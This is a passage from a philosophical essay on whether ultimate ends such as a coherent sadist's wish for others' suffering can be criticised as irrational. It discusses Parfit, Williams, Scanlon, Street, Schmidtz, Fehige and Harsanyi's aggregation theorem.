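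This version restores most of the force of Parfit's example. Street could object that the man in the machine wants his pain to stop only because he is mistaken about the date, and that he would stop minding if someone told him the truth. But when he makes his choice, he knows that nobody will tell him and that he will feel the agony in full. His later mistake about the date does not seem to make that agony less worth avoiding.

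Still, the reaction that the man is irrational is not enough for Parfit's argument, because Gibbard can explain it without any reason that is independent of people's attitudes. On Gibbard's theory, to call the man irrational is roughly to plan to choose Wednesday in his position, and nearly everyone has such a plan. So the example shows that people criticise coherent, informed preferences as irrational, but not that the criticism must refer to a reason that holds whatever anyone wants.

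People also think the timing of a pain can matter. Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, recounts Parfit's case of a patient who wakes up in hospital with no memory of the past few hours. Either he had a ten-hour operation without anaesthetic yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, because then the pain is over. Most philosophers find it reasonable for him to prefer the much greater pain because of when it happens.

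A critic who condemned the Tuesday man by claiming that timing never matters would have to condemn the patient too. She could say that whether a pain is over matters more than whether it falls on a Tuesday, but she would then be relying on a judgement about which differences matter. Phillips suggests that preferences like the patient's are neither rational nor irrational. She holds that we can assess a preference about pain only if the person could adequately imagine both alternatives from the inside. A condition like this would not protect Victor from criticism, since he can imagine his victims' agony perfectly well.

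### Is Victor like the Tuesday man?

Victor wants others to be in agony on every day of the week and at any distance from his house, so he doesn't draw an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. In 1984 Parfit himself said that having no concern for others, though deplorable, may not be irrational. Victor goes further than unconcern, but the charge of arbitrariness doesn't apply to him either.

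Parfit's more general claim, that it is irrational to want something worth avoiding, fits Victor better. Parfit's example is someone who simply wants to be in great pain at some future time, and who knows that he won't enjoy the pain, feel less guilty because of it or benefit in any other way. Most people would call his desire irrational. To criticise Victor in the same way, Ruth has to claim that other people's agony is worth avoiding too, and that this gives a reason even to someone who doesn't care about them.

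Parfit defended reasons of this kind at length in *On What Matters* (2011). According to Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, the first part of the book mainly aims to argue against subjectivists, who think people's reasons depend solely on their desires and aims, or on those they would have if they knew more. Objectivists such as Parfit think reasons depend on the facts. For Parfit, what agony is like gives everyone a reason to want to avoid it. He also denied that people have any reason to satisfy their desires for their own sake, a position the reviewer in The New York Review of Books called radical.

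T. M. Scanlon takes a similar view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He explains a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of something, and he doesn't think anyone can explain "counts in favour of" without using the idea of a reason again. If he and Parfit are right, Ruth can tell Victor that his victims' agony counts against causing it. She would be making a claim about the agony, and neither his desires nor hers would make that claim true.

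### Parfit's Agony Argument

In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel (2011) examines what he takes to be Parfit's favourite argument. According to this argument, we all have a reason now to avoid future agony. But someone could fail to care about his future agony, and subjectivism would then imply that he has no such reason. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel is a subjectivist, but he accepts that everyone has this reason and tries to show that his theory can explain it. In his view, being in agony involves disliking one's state, and disliking something is a kind of desire. So anyone who will be in agony will have a reason to make it stop. Sobel adds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help her later self get it. He compares this principle to the means-end norm. He says both start from something the person cares about at some time in her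 life, so neither adds a new concern.

Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, objects that Sobel has assumed what he needs to prove. Both agree that a person's reasons come from what she cares about, but they disagree about whether this includes what she will care about later. Pointing out that she will still be the same person doesn't settle this. A birthday in ten years' time will be her birthday, but that doesn't mean she should celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines learning that he will lose all his intellectual interests and live only for money. He sees nothing wrong with such a life but isn't attracted to it, and he doubts that he must start working towards it now.

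Shemmer himself thinks future reasons only sometimes count in the present. He imagines a careless young hiker who jumps between rocks at the edge of a cliff and says he doesn't care if he ends up in a wheelchair. People are often wrong about what they care about, so Shemmer thinks they can have good reason to adopt stable policies about their future instead of trusting every passing attitude. The hiker may therefore have a reason to be careful even though he sincerely denies it. But Shemmer doesn't think everybody must have such a reason, so he rejects Parfit's starting point.

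Even if Sobel is right, his principle only carries reasons from one time to another within the same life. The people Victor wants to hurt will have reasons to escape the pain, but the principle doesn't make those reasons Victor's. If a subjectivist added a principle that carried reasons from one person to another, Victor would have a reason that did not come from anything he wanted at any time, and the theory would hardly be subjectivist any more.

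Parfit's argument has the same limitation. Someone could agree that we all have a reason to avoid our own future agony, and that subjectivism is therefore false, but still deny that we all have a reason to care about other people's agony. Parfit could point out that agony is equally bad for whoever is in it, but Victor already knows this and thinks agony is worth causing because it is bad for the person in it.

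### Williams's cruel husband

Bernard Williams thought claims like Parfit's are wrong to attribute reasons to people regardless of their motives. In his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from motives he already has. These motives can include loyalties, personal projects and dispositions to feel or judge in certain ways, as well as cravings. He also allows deliberation to correct false beliefs, so a man who wants gin and mistakes petrol for it has no reason to drink the petrol.

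In *Internal Reasons and the Obscurity of Blame* (1989), Williams imagines a man who treats his wife badly. A critic tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her, because she is his wife, and he replies that he really doesn't care. Williams allows the critic to call him ungrateful, inconsiderate, sexist, selfish and brutal, and to say that it would be better if he were nicer. But Williams sees no sense in adding that the man has a reason to be nicer if nothing in his outlook could lead him to treat her better.

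Williams starts from the idea that a reason must be something a person could act on. If there is a reason for the husband to be kind, he must be able to be kind for that reason, and it would then help explain what he did. But a reason that exists regardless of his motives cannot explain his action unless he comes to accept it. Williams asks how the husband could reason his way to accepting it when none of his motives leads there. He suspects that critics who insist on such reasons are often bluffing.

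Most actual husbands would be open to the critic's charge. A man who says he doesn't care may also want his children to respect him, or may feel ashamed when he remembers how his own father behaved. If he thought about these things, he might find that he had a reason to change. Victor differs because, in the story, he has no such motive for Ruth to find. Williams's condition alone does not protect him from the charge, because if Korsgaard's argument from agency had worked, sound deliberation would have led everyone, including Victor, to respect other people.

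Philosophers who believe in desire-independent reasons have replied that someone can come to see a reason without deliberating his way to it. John McDowell argued in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995) that a person might need something more like a conversion. A man who had always heard jazz as noise could learn to hear what is good in it, without inferring this from anything he liked before. The husband might come to see that his wife's unhappiness had mattered all along. Williams could answer that a conversion can go in either direction. Ruth might wake up thinking she now saw that suffering was worth causing. To say whether a change in Ruth or Victor was an improvement, one already needs a view about what there is reason to want.

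Scanlon thinks Williams concedes too much by letting the critic call the husband inconsiderate and brutal. Calling someone inconsiderate, Scanlon argues, is saying that the person fails to respond to considerations we regard as reasons. He seems right about what the critic thinks. But a subjectivist can accept that the critic has reasons to treat the wife well, and can find the husband defective for lacking the concerns that give people such reasons, without agreeing that the husband has those reasons.

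Parfit suspected that he and Williams meant different things by "reason", a worry that Kirchin sets out. If "we have most reason to do something" just meant that doing it would best fulfil our informed desires, the claim that we have most reason to fulfil our informed desires would be true by definition, and so empty. Parfit and Williams could then both be right about the husband, because they would be talking about different things.

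But the difference seems to be more than verbal. Parfit and Williams can agree that the husband is cruel and that no amount of reflection would change him, and still disagree about whether his wife's misery counts for him against treating her as he does. Parfit would say it does, and Williams would say it doesn't.

### Reasons that come from what a person values

Humean theories of reasons go further than Williams's condition, because they also explain where reasons come from. Donald Hubin defends one in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). Critics had argued that Humeans face a dilemma. If they hold that people ought to pursue what they value, they accept a requirement that doesn't come from anyone's values, and if they don't hold this, their theory has no normative content. Hubin replies that Humeans assess actions from the agent's own normative perspective,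 rather than from no particular point of view. Causing agony makes good sense from Victor's perspective. Hubin can agree that it makes no sense from Ruth's, but he does not think there is a further perspective from which to decide between them.

A person can still be wrong about her reasons on such a theory. Julia Driver, in a chapter of Kirchin's book, describes Mary, who goes to medical school because she believes she most wants to be productive. After a few years her life feels empty. She discovers that she had wanted work she found meaningful, and she becomes a foreign-aid worker. A Humean can say she had a reason to do aid work all along, because it served a desire she had not recognised.

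As *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* explains, Street thinks that a person's judgements about what she has reason to do create her reasons. These include whatever follows from her judgements and the facts. A woman who judges that she must get to Rome at once has a reason to take a plane if it is the only way, even if she hasn't realised this. When judgements conflict, the deeper one determines her reasons. Someone with a nut allergy may think she has every reason to eat a bowl of chilli that contains nuts, but she also thinks she has every reason to live a long and healthy life. The second judgement is deeper because it supports much more of what she values.

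The article's own objection concerns people whose judgements conflict but are equally shallow. Suppose a customer judges that he ought to choose the soup over the salad, and also that he ought to choose the salad over the soup. Street's theory treats such contradictory judgements as no judgements at all, so he seems to have no reason to choose either, however tasty and cheap both are. This objection doesn't apply to Victor, because he never contradicts himself. He raises a more familiar problem for Street's theory, which implies that he has a reason to torture people if he judges that he has one.

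Street thinks philosophers have to accept some conclusions of this kind. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she points out that evolution has strongly influenced what people value. If there are facts about reasons that hold whatever anyone values, then either evolution's influence was unrelated to those facts or it led people towards them. If it was unrelated, she argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be anywhere near correct. If it led people towards them, we would have to believe that our ancestors survived because they recognised truths about reasons. She thinks a simpler explanation is that creatures who cared about their children left more descendants, whether or not there was any independent reason to care.

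Parfit was confident that people can recognise such truths, but he thought this confidence depended partly on whether people would reach similar normative beliefs if they knew all the other facts, reflected carefully and were free of distorting influences. If Victor meets these conditions, his disagreement is a problem for Parfit. Parfit could reply that something must be distorting Victor's judgement, but he would have to identify it without assuming that Victor is wrong. Otherwise he would face the same difficulty as Smith, who could not exclude arrogant reasoners from his convergence claim without arguing in a circle.

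Driver looks for a middle position. Like Hume, she thinks people judging character need to correct for their own situation by taking up a "general point of view". A commander, for example, can admire the strength of an enemy's fortifications while wishing they would collapse. From the general point of view, social and sympathetic creatures disapprove of killing for fun, so Driver concludes that the coherent Caligula has no reason to harm others, even though he wants to. She accepts that this would not apply to rational beings without social lives or sympathy.

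Driver's theory probably doesn't apply to Victor. He understands how people judge him from the general point of view and can predict their verdicts as well as Ruth can, but he lacks the sympathy that would make those verdicts matter to him. If Driver includes him because he lives among sympathetic people, his reason seems to come from their attitudes rather than his own. If she leaves him out, Ruth can appeal to the theory when arguing with most people, but not with him.

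Many people feel that this makes wrongness too dependent on human nature, since torture would be wrong in any possible world. Driver grants that Parfit's view fits this feeling better, but she doubts that necessity provides the support people want. If the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is true, it is necessarily true, but there may be no single explanation of why it holds. Pain might likewise be bad in every possible world without anything to explain why, and Driver thinks such a truth could still seem arbitrary.

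### A coherent person who expects the future to reverse the past

People who believe in desire-independent reasons can point out that coherence isn't enough for rational belief either. Suppose a machine shows one ball a day, either white or black. Ada expects the future to resemble the past. After n balls, k of them white, her probability that the next is white is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Nora expects the opposite and uses (n − k + 1)/(n + 2). If the first eight balls are white, Ada's probability that the ninth will be white is 9/10, and Nora's is 1/10.

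Both women obey the laws of probability. For each of them, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to 1. Both also change their expectations in the way their earlier beliefs require. Telling Nora that her predictions usually fail doesn't help, because she expects the future to reverse the past and so takes her failures as a sign that she is about to succeed.

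Ada and Nora do differ in how they treat the order of the balls. Ada gives "white, white, black" and "white, black, white" the same probability, 1/12, while Nora gives them 1/8 and 1/6. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that someone who treats order as irrelevant, however long the sequence, cannot expect the future to reverse the past. But coherence doesn't require anyone to treat order as irrelevant, and it would often be silly to do so with the weather.

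Almost everyone would call Nora irrational. If they are right, rational belief requires more than coherence, so a Humean cannot reject reasons against ultimate ends merely because those reasons would also require more than coherence.

But unlike Victor, Nora would be mistaken by a standard she accepts if the next ball were white, because she wants to predict its colour correctly. Full information would also end the two women's disagreement, because the ball's colour is one of the facts. Ruth and Victor already have full information, and they still disagree. The facts therefore give beliefs a standard of correctness that ends seem to lack. Parfit would say that facts about what is worth wanting provide such a standard for ends, but whether there are such facts is the point in dispute.

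But this anchor doesn't explain everything about evidence. Suppose the ninth ball is black. Nora predicted it correctly, but most people would still say that eight white balls gave her no good reason to expect it. If she knew the colours of all the balls, she would know which predictions were true, but not what her evidence had supported. Claims about evidence therefore resemble claims about reasons for ends, since neither coherence nor the ordinary facts seem to settle them.

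A Humean might say that evidence gives people reasons only because they want true beliefs. Thomas Kelly, whose work with McGrath led Smith to abandon his argument for convergence, challenged this in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). Suppose a man doesn't want to know how a film ends, but someone who has seen it tells him. The man now has good reason to believe what he heard, although he would much rather have no belief about it.

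Kelly's example suggests that some reasons for belief don't depend on desires. But there could be such reasons for beliefs and none for ultimate ends. Gibbard would also treat Nora much as he treats Victor, since his theory covers what to believe as well as what to do. On his view, someone who calls her irrational rejects her way of forming beliefs, even for the case of being her. The comparison with belief makes reasons-based criticism of ends seem less strange, but it doesn't show that agony gives Victor a reason.

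### Why some who believe in such reasons won't call Victor irrational

Suppose that other people's agony does give Victor a reason not to want it. He would then be mistaken about reasons, perhaps badly, but on Scanlon's view he need not be irrational. Scanlon calls people irrational only when they fail to respond to what they themselves judge to be reasons, as when a man decides that he has every reason to stop drinking and then pours himself another glass. Victor does not judge that agony counts against an act, so his attitudes match his judgements. Like a reader who cannot see what is good about a poem, he has missed something without contradicting himself.

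Others hesitate because they separate what is rational from what is right. Parfit observed in 1984 that philosophers had come to doubt that reason requires people to act morally. Many philosophers would say that a thief who will never be caught has enough reason to steal because he gains from it, so he may be acting wrongly without being irrational.

Victor cannot defend himself in this way, because he isn't after pleasure or profit. If agony gives everyone a reason not to cause it, the only thing in his situation that seems to count in favour of causing it is his wanting the agony, and Parfit denied that wanting something gives a person any reason to bring it about. In Parfit's broad sense of "irrational", which covers everything open to rational criticism, Victor would then be more irrational than the thief, although he reasons at least as well.

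## Can people reason about ultimate ends, and would ideal agents need to?

Victor's end is already fixed when the story begins, so the story doesn't consider how he came by it. But ordinary people seem to think about what to live for, sometimes for years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* asks whether the norms of deliberation help people reflect critically on their ends or help only with means. Aristotle said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted him in the title of a paper from the early 1960s, *Deliberation Is of Ends*. If Kolnai was right, there may be a way to criticise ultimate ends that the story of Ruth and Victor leaves out.

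### Thinking about a career

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) discusses Kate, a teenager who does not know what she wants to do with her life but knows she wants to do something. She becomes a surgeon, and in time she values surgery for its own sake. Philosophers have described several kinds of thinking that could have led her to value it that way.

Suppose Kate wants to do useful work. She can't look for means to this end yet, because she hasn't decided what would count as achieving it. She thinks about teaching, nursing and surgery, and concludes that for her, useful work means repairing injured bodies. David Wiggins, a British philosopher, thought that much deliberation takes this form. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an amusing evening mostly needs to work out what would qualify as one. Aristotle thought that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions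 do. Wiggins (1980) suggests in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that this makes sense if choosing includes specifying one's end, since a self-indulgent man's choices then show how he misconceives his end.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, distinguishes specifying an end from finding means to it and from applying a rule. A person can deduce what to do from a rule only if it covers every possible act without exception. Kate's wish to do useful work is not such a rule, so she can add detail to it without breaking it or merely applying it.

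She might still add the detail arbitrarily. Richardson's earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that people should specify an end in whatever way best fits all their other ends, and extends this method to ultimate ends. Suppose Kate also wants to live near her father and to play jazz guitar. She chooses general surgery, which she can practise in her home town, over transplant surgery, which she can't. She also decides she wants to play for friends rather than for a living. She has changed her idea of useful work to suit her family, and her idea of a musical life to suit her work.

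Schmidtz's own account starts from the fact that Kate wanted to settle on a career before she wanted any particular one. He calls such an end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Kate chooses surgery in order to have a career, but Schmidtz argues that she need not always operate for that reason, because people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. An academic may cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a job, and go on writing after he retires. If Kate had wanted only prestige, she would have no reason to operate once she stopped caring about it. Her wish to settle on a career disappears as soon as she has settled on one, yet she still has her reason to operate.

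Schmidtz also explains why people want to acquire ends at all. Nobody chooses survival as an end, but people with nothing to live for tend to lose the will to survive. So a person who wants to survive has a reason to find things to live for. Once Kate has her patients and her husband, she wants to survive for their sake as well. Each end now supports another in a circle, so none lacks a justification.

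People can compare possible ends by asking how much each would give them to live for. Kate's friends, for example, find her guitar playing intolerable, so a career in music would never make her feel competent. An end should also be challenging but not hopeless. Someone may find more to live for in coaching a children's football team than in trying to end world hunger, if the larger task only overwhelms him. If no option stands out, Kate may have to pick one and hope to grow into it. Schmidtz doesn't think this makes the choice irrational, since people do the same when they need a car and no car on sale is clearly the best.

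Kate might also learn from experience what is worth wanting, as Elijah Millgram argues in *Practical Induction* (1997). Suppose she watches her first operation expecting to be bored, and finds herself absorbed. After a dozen more, she notices that she enjoys the long and difficult ones most, and concludes that difficult work of this kind is worth doing. Millgram thinks that pleasant and unpleasant experiences serve as observations, and that people generalise from them about what matters, much as they generalise about the weather. He argues that people need to learn this way because they keep encountering things their existing desires did not prepare them for.

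### Fehige's instrumentalist reply

Instrumentalists, who hold a version of the Humean view, can accept that Kate thought hard but say that she only found means to, or parts or consequences of, what she already wanted. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, gives this answer, using an unusually demanding definition of desire. In his view, a person wants something for its own sake if a full and vivid thought of it would please her, or at least please her more than the thought of its absence. A plumber thinking only about a dripping tap still wants his children to be happy, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he turned his mind to it.

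The pleasure is in the thought of what the person wants, and the thing wanted need not be pleasure. Fehige's example is someone who wants flowers to grow on his grave.

Brandt used vivid information to test the desires people already have. For Fehige, anything that would not survive a full and vivid grasp of its object was never a desire. People can therefore be wrong about their own ultimate ends, and discovering what they are can be hard, but it doesn't create or remove any ends.

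Fehige applies this to Richardson's story about a politician who plans to impress voters by helping the homeless. As the politician thinks the plan over, he sees how appalling their condition is, and using them for his campaign begins to disgust him. He ends up wanting to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson says deliberation has given the politician a new ultimate end, while Fehige says the politician has discovered an end he already had. Fehige asks in what sense a person could have wanted something if he would stop wanting it as soon as he looked at it a little harder.

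Fehige's question is a good one to ask about the desire the politician loses. If the politician wanted to use the homeless only while he kept their misery out of his mind, perhaps he never wanted to use people in that condition. It is harder to believe that he had wanted to help them all along, because nothing he did or felt before that day showed such a wish. Fehige ascribes it to him mainly on the ground that he would have been moved if he had thought about them properly. One could equally well say that he was capable of coming to care. Both philosophers agree that he should now help.

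The instrumentalist's redescription is entirely convincing when applied to Schmidtz's account of choosing ends. Schmidtz himself says that he relies only on means-end reasoning, and that he shows how ultimate ends can be rational as choices, not as ends in themselves. The redescription explains why Kate looked for a husband, but not why she would mourn him if he died. If she had loved him only in order to have someone to live for, she could simply look for a replacement. An instrumentalist can accept this too, because her love for this particular man is now one of her ultimate ends and gives her reasons without support from the wish that led her to it.

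The redescription also works for simple cases of specification. Someone who wants exercise may decide to run two miles, and the run is part of getting exercise, not a cause of it. She already knows what counts as exercise, so she is not deliberating about her end. Schmidtz makes the same point with a man who wonders whether to wear a maroon tie but not whether to wear a suit.

Kate's case is harder, because she doesn't yet know what counts as useful work. Fehige would tell her to picture each career vividly and see which pleases her most. But suppose surgery delights her when she pictures a patient waking up, and nursing delights her when she pictures sitting with someone who is frightened. Which career she prefers may depend on which scene she dwells on, and until she decides what matters in the work, there may be no fact about what she really wants. Fehige expects to refine his definition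 to handle awkward cases, and he already excludes thoughts that please someone only because she is drugged or half asleep. Telling Kate which scene to dwell on would be a different kind of refinement, because it requires a view about which features of a career are important.

An instrumentalist could still refuse to call Kate's decision reasoning. Richardson concedes in *Practical reasoning*, an earlier chapter of the same book, that he and his opponents share no core concept of rationality, so he can't refute them just by producing a counterexample. But even if Kate wasn't reasoning, her decision was very different from tossing a coin, because she compared the options, noticed that some suited her other ends better than others, and could have explained her decision to a friend.

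### Lessons, pills and conflicts

One of Fehige's two answers to Millgram is that surprising things reveal desires that people would have had all along if they had managed to imagine those things vividly. This fits Kate's first operation quite well, because she expected boredom after never having pictured an operation properly, and then learned a fact about what she enjoys. It fits less well if years of practice changed her. At sixteen she might have pictured four hours of stitching with perfect accuracy and found the thought tedious, while at forty she looks forward to it.

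Fehige's other answer applies to cases like that. He thinks what is good for a person is the fulfilment of her desires, so if the new desire is good for Kate, she already had reason to acquire it. He stresses that instrumentalists can accept that people may have reason to change their desires. A man may have good reason to get over a woman who will never love him, for example, because he would then have fewer frustrated desires. In Fehige's view, the only good reason to change an ultimate end is that more of one's desires will be fulfilled as a result.

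This standard has a strange implication for someone like Ruth. Suppose suffering will spread whatever she does, and a pill would make her want it to spread. If she takes the pill, she will get what she wants, and if she refuses, she will be frustrated for the rest of her life, so the standard favours taking it. She would surely refuse, because she wants people to flourish, and having her own desires fulfilled is no substitute for that. Fehige assumes for simplicity that a person's past desires still count after she has lost them, but that doesn't help here, since Ruth's present desire will be frustrated either way. He also says that nobody has reason to change so much that she would no longer be the same person, and perhaps the pill would do that. But Ruth's reason for refusing seems to have more to do with the people who will suffer than with her own continued existence. In that world, her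 end would be open to criticism under Fehige's test, and Victor's would not.

In another argument, Millgram rejects the claim that desires give people reasons by themselves. Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, counts this argument as part of a powerful attack on instrumentalism. Nobody can believe at will that it is raining, because a belief adopted for a reward wouldn't be a guide to the weather, and it would be foolish to reason from it. Millgram thinks that desires are similar. If Kate could make herself want to collect bottle tops at will, the new desire would hardly give her a reason to start. He concludes that a desire has to be based on something, such as experience of what is worth having. Fehige defines a desire as a disposition to be pleased by a thought, which gives a different explanation of why people can't want things at will. They can't decide what will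 please them.

The instrumentalist's account of how people adjust their ends to each other is convincing when the problem is a shortage of time or money. Kate cannot be both a touring guitarist and a surgeon, and Fehige agrees that she should cultivate desires she can satisfy together. But when Richardson talks about ends that fit, he seems to mean more than ends that a person can pursue together. Kate may come to see her care for her patients as continuous with her care for her father, and each may then make more sense to her in light of the other. Counting fulfilled desires doesn't capture this unity, and an instrumentalist would have to say that it is valuable only to people who want it.

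### What would be left for an ideal planner?

An agent in one of Gibbard's hyperstates has no vague ends to make specific, because her plan covers every situation in full detail. She has nothing to learn from experience, and her ends don't conflict. She has also settled what to live for. If people reason about their ends only when those ends are vague, untested, in conflict or too few, she never reasons about hers.

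One explanation is that these were never ways of criticising ultimate ends. When Kate's friends pressed her to say what she meant by useful work, or told her to watch an operation before deciding, they were pointing out that her plans were incomplete or that she lacked experience. Once she had dealt with these problems, her friends had nothing left to say against her end. On this view, idealisation removes objections to the muddled way someone holds an end, and no objections to the end itself remain.

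The other explanation is that idealisation removes the conditions in which people reason about ends, so it can't show whether such reasoning exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a view on which reasoning is a capacity to settle questions. On that view, an agent who has settled every question has nothing left to reason about. She never has to work out which train to catch, for instance, but working that out is still reasoning when ordinary people do it.

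Schmidtz makes a related complaint about *Homo economicus*, the profit-maximising agent of economic models, who never wonders whether profit is worth pursuing because economists stipulated that he wants it. The complaint is about where the agent's ends come from, not how much he knows, but it also applies to Victor. Victor didn't reason his way to his end because the philosophers who invented him stipulated it.

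Gibbard's model also can't distinguish good reasoning about ends from luck. Suppose Kate's wish to do useful work is consistent with three complete plans, in which she becomes a surgeon, a nurse or a teacher. In one version, she spends a year comparing them with everything else she cares about, and chooses surgery. In another, she rolls a die, and it comes up surgery. She may have exactly the same consistent plan in both. The model records which plans she has ruled out, but not whether she ruled them out for good reasons.

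So the second explanation is right that people can reason about ends, but it doesn't follow that this reasoning could show Victor to be mistaken. A traveller's finished plan can still be wrong, because there may be no train at the time she has chosen. The accounts of reasoning about ends also offer standards that a person's ends can fail, but Victor's seem to meet them. Suppose he began with a vague wish to have a great effect on other people's lives, and specified it as making them suffer. His other ends fit this one perfectly. It is demanding, draws on his talents and will never run out, so it gives him a great deal to live for. Experience has confirmed it, since every success has pleased him.

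An Aristotelian might reply that Victor has misunderstood the end that all human beings share, which is to live well. But Victor can agree that he wants to live well and say that causing suffering is how he does it. Because he is consistent, his own idea of living well doesn't exclude cruelty. The Aristotelian therefore needs a further premise about what living well involves, and if she claims that this premise binds Victor whatever he wants, she is making a reasons-based criticism. Anyone who proposes a standard for good reasoning about ends faces the same dilemma. Either Victor accepts the standard, in which case he already meets it because he is ideally coherent, or he rejects it, and it can't support a shared-standard criticism.

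This result does not carry over to cruel people in real life, because none of them has finished deliberating. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds nothing as important as chess, partly because his devotion to the game has left him less able to care about anything else. A friend could ask him what he had hoped chess would give him and what will be left if he tires of it, and could persuade him to spend a month doing something different. A man who enjoys humiliating people may be open to the same questions. He may have only a vague idea of what he wants from it, and he may never have tried living differently. If he answers honestly, he may stop wanting to humiliate people, even for its own sake.

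## If rationality does not rank ultimate ends, what can?

Ruth's utility function assigns flourishing the highest utility, and Victor's assigns it the lowest. Each function describes how one agent ranks outcomes. Neither ranks Ruth's end against Victor's, so we can't use either function to determine which end is better.

We could try to rank the functions by asking what happens when somebody has a given end. Suppose a third agent is about to appear, powerful enough to get whatever she wants. People will flourish if she has Ruth's end and suffer if she has Victor's.

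| Whose utilities we use | The newcomer has Ruth's end | The newcomer has Victor's end |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's | 1 | 0 |
| Victor's | 0 | 1 |

Each end usually scores best by its own owner's numbers, but there are exceptions. A miser who wants all the gold, for example, would prefer that other people not care about gold. In both cases the numbers measure how useful it is to someone for others to have an end, not whether the end is worth having.

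We could instead compare how fully each agent gets what they want. But like Fehige's test, this would favour whoever wants what is going to happen anyway.

We need a standpoint for ranking the two ends that Ruth's and Victor's utility functions don't supply. Ruth can judge from her own plan, but Victor can do the same from his, and they reach the impasse Gibbard describes. A theorist might put both agents' utilities on a common scale and add them up. Or the two might use a procedure, such as bargaining, that doesn't require them to agree about ends.

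To add people's utilities, we have to choose a unit for each person's scale. If *u* is Ruth's utility for an outcome, Victor's is 1 − *u*, and the sum is always 1. But 10(1 − *u*) represents Victor's preferences equally well, and then the sum is 10 − 9*u*, which is highest when people suffer. Victor makes the same choices on either scale, so we can't use his choices to decide which sum to use.

### Harsanyi's theorem

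The economist John Harsanyi proved two theorems in the 1950s that are relevant to this question. The better known, often called the aggregation theorem, is about an overall ranking of prospects, such as one that a moral theory or an impartial official might give. It has three conditions.

1. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of decision theory.
2. The overall ranking satisfies them too.
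3. The overall ranking respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the overall ranking. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the overall ranking puts the first higher.

(Theorists state the third condition in several ways. Gibbard requires only that what is better for everyone be better overall, but Ruth and Victor never prefer the same thing, so their case needs the fuller version.)

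Harsanyi's conclusion is that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight greater than zero

Here is a rough version of the argument for two people. If each person gets the same utility from two prospects, unanimity requires the prospects to tie overall, so W can depend only on u₁ and u₂. All three rankings satisfy the axioms, so u₁, u₂ and W each assign a gamble the average value of its possible outcomes. A coin toss between prospects worth 2 and 6, for example, is worth 4. W can average in this way only if it changes at a constant rate with u₁ and at a constant rate with u₂. Those rates are the weights, and the second half of the unanimity condition lets us choose positive ones.

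The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights are. In one of Gibbard's examples, Ida's utility is 9 and Jay's is 1 in state A, while in state B Ida's is 5 and Jay's is 3. With equal weights, A ranks higher, by 10 to 8. If we count Jay's utility three times, B ranks higher, by 14 to 12. Both rankings satisfy all three conditions.

Giving everyone's interests equal weight seems fair, but "equal" has no meaning without a common unit. Harsanyi proposed to find one by imagining what it would be like to be each person, and Gibbard adopts a version of this. Suppose one person thrives on controversy and another on dogma, and a society can either let the first speak freely or protect the second from offence. To compare their interests, Gibbard asks which person to provide for if one has an even chance of being like either. People with similar outlooks may well agree, but on Gibbard's view this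 is a planning question, so Ruth and Victor are liable to answer it differently.

### Adding up opposite utilities

Suppose we accept the numbers from 0 to 1 as they stand, and give Ruth's utility a weight of *a* and Victor's a weight of *b*. The sum is

W = *au* + *b*(1 − *u*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*u*

| Weights (Ruth, Victor) | Flourishing | Status quo | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
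| 2 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

Harsanyi's conditions allow only three results: if the weights are equal, every outcome gets the same total; if Ruth's weight is even slightly larger, the overall ranking is exactly hers; and if Victor's is larger, it is exactly his.

The unanimity condition prevents a mediator from compromising by ranking the status quo above both extremes. Ruth and Victor are both indifferent between the status quo and an even chance of flourishing or suffering, so a mediator who preferred the status quo to that gamble would overrule them both. Many people would sympathise with her caution and drop the condition, but the caution would then come from her, since neither party shares it.

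Harsanyi would also count the people whose suffering is at stake. Suppose there are *n* of them and each has the same utilities as Ruth, since their own lives are involved. With equal weights the total is *u* + (1 − *u*) + *nu* = 1 + *nu*, so a single potential victim is enough to make flourishing best. Most people want this verdict, but it depends on how many people have each set of preferences. In a world with ten potential victims, Ruth, and a hundred people like Victor, the total is 11*u* + 100(1 − *u*) = 100 − 89*u*, and suffering is best.

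Harsanyi saw this danger, and in 1977 he proposed leaving antisocial preferences such as sadism out of the sum. This would exclude Victor's end, but somebody would first have to judge it unfit to count, and adding up preferences was meant to replace that judgement.

Gibbard reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. He points out that any decent person's preferences cover much more than her own benefit, and he wants the sum to include only benefits. It might then exclude Victor's wish for others to suffer, because that wish isn't about his own life, and Ruth's wish for others to flourish, for the same reason. It would still include the victims' interest in not being hurt, which nobody else's benefit need outweigh. Gibbard doesn't think that people can infer what counts as a benefit from anyone's preferences, however well informed. They have to decide this as part of deciding how to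 live together.

### Bargaining from the status quo

Ruth and Victor could try to strike a deal without a common scale, since each only has to compare the deal with what would happen otherwise. Both have a utility of 0.5 at the status quo. Ruth will accept a change only if it gives her more than 0.5, but that would leave Victor with less than 0.5, so he would refuse. A lottery doesn't help, because it takes from Victor's expected utility whatever it adds to Ruth's.

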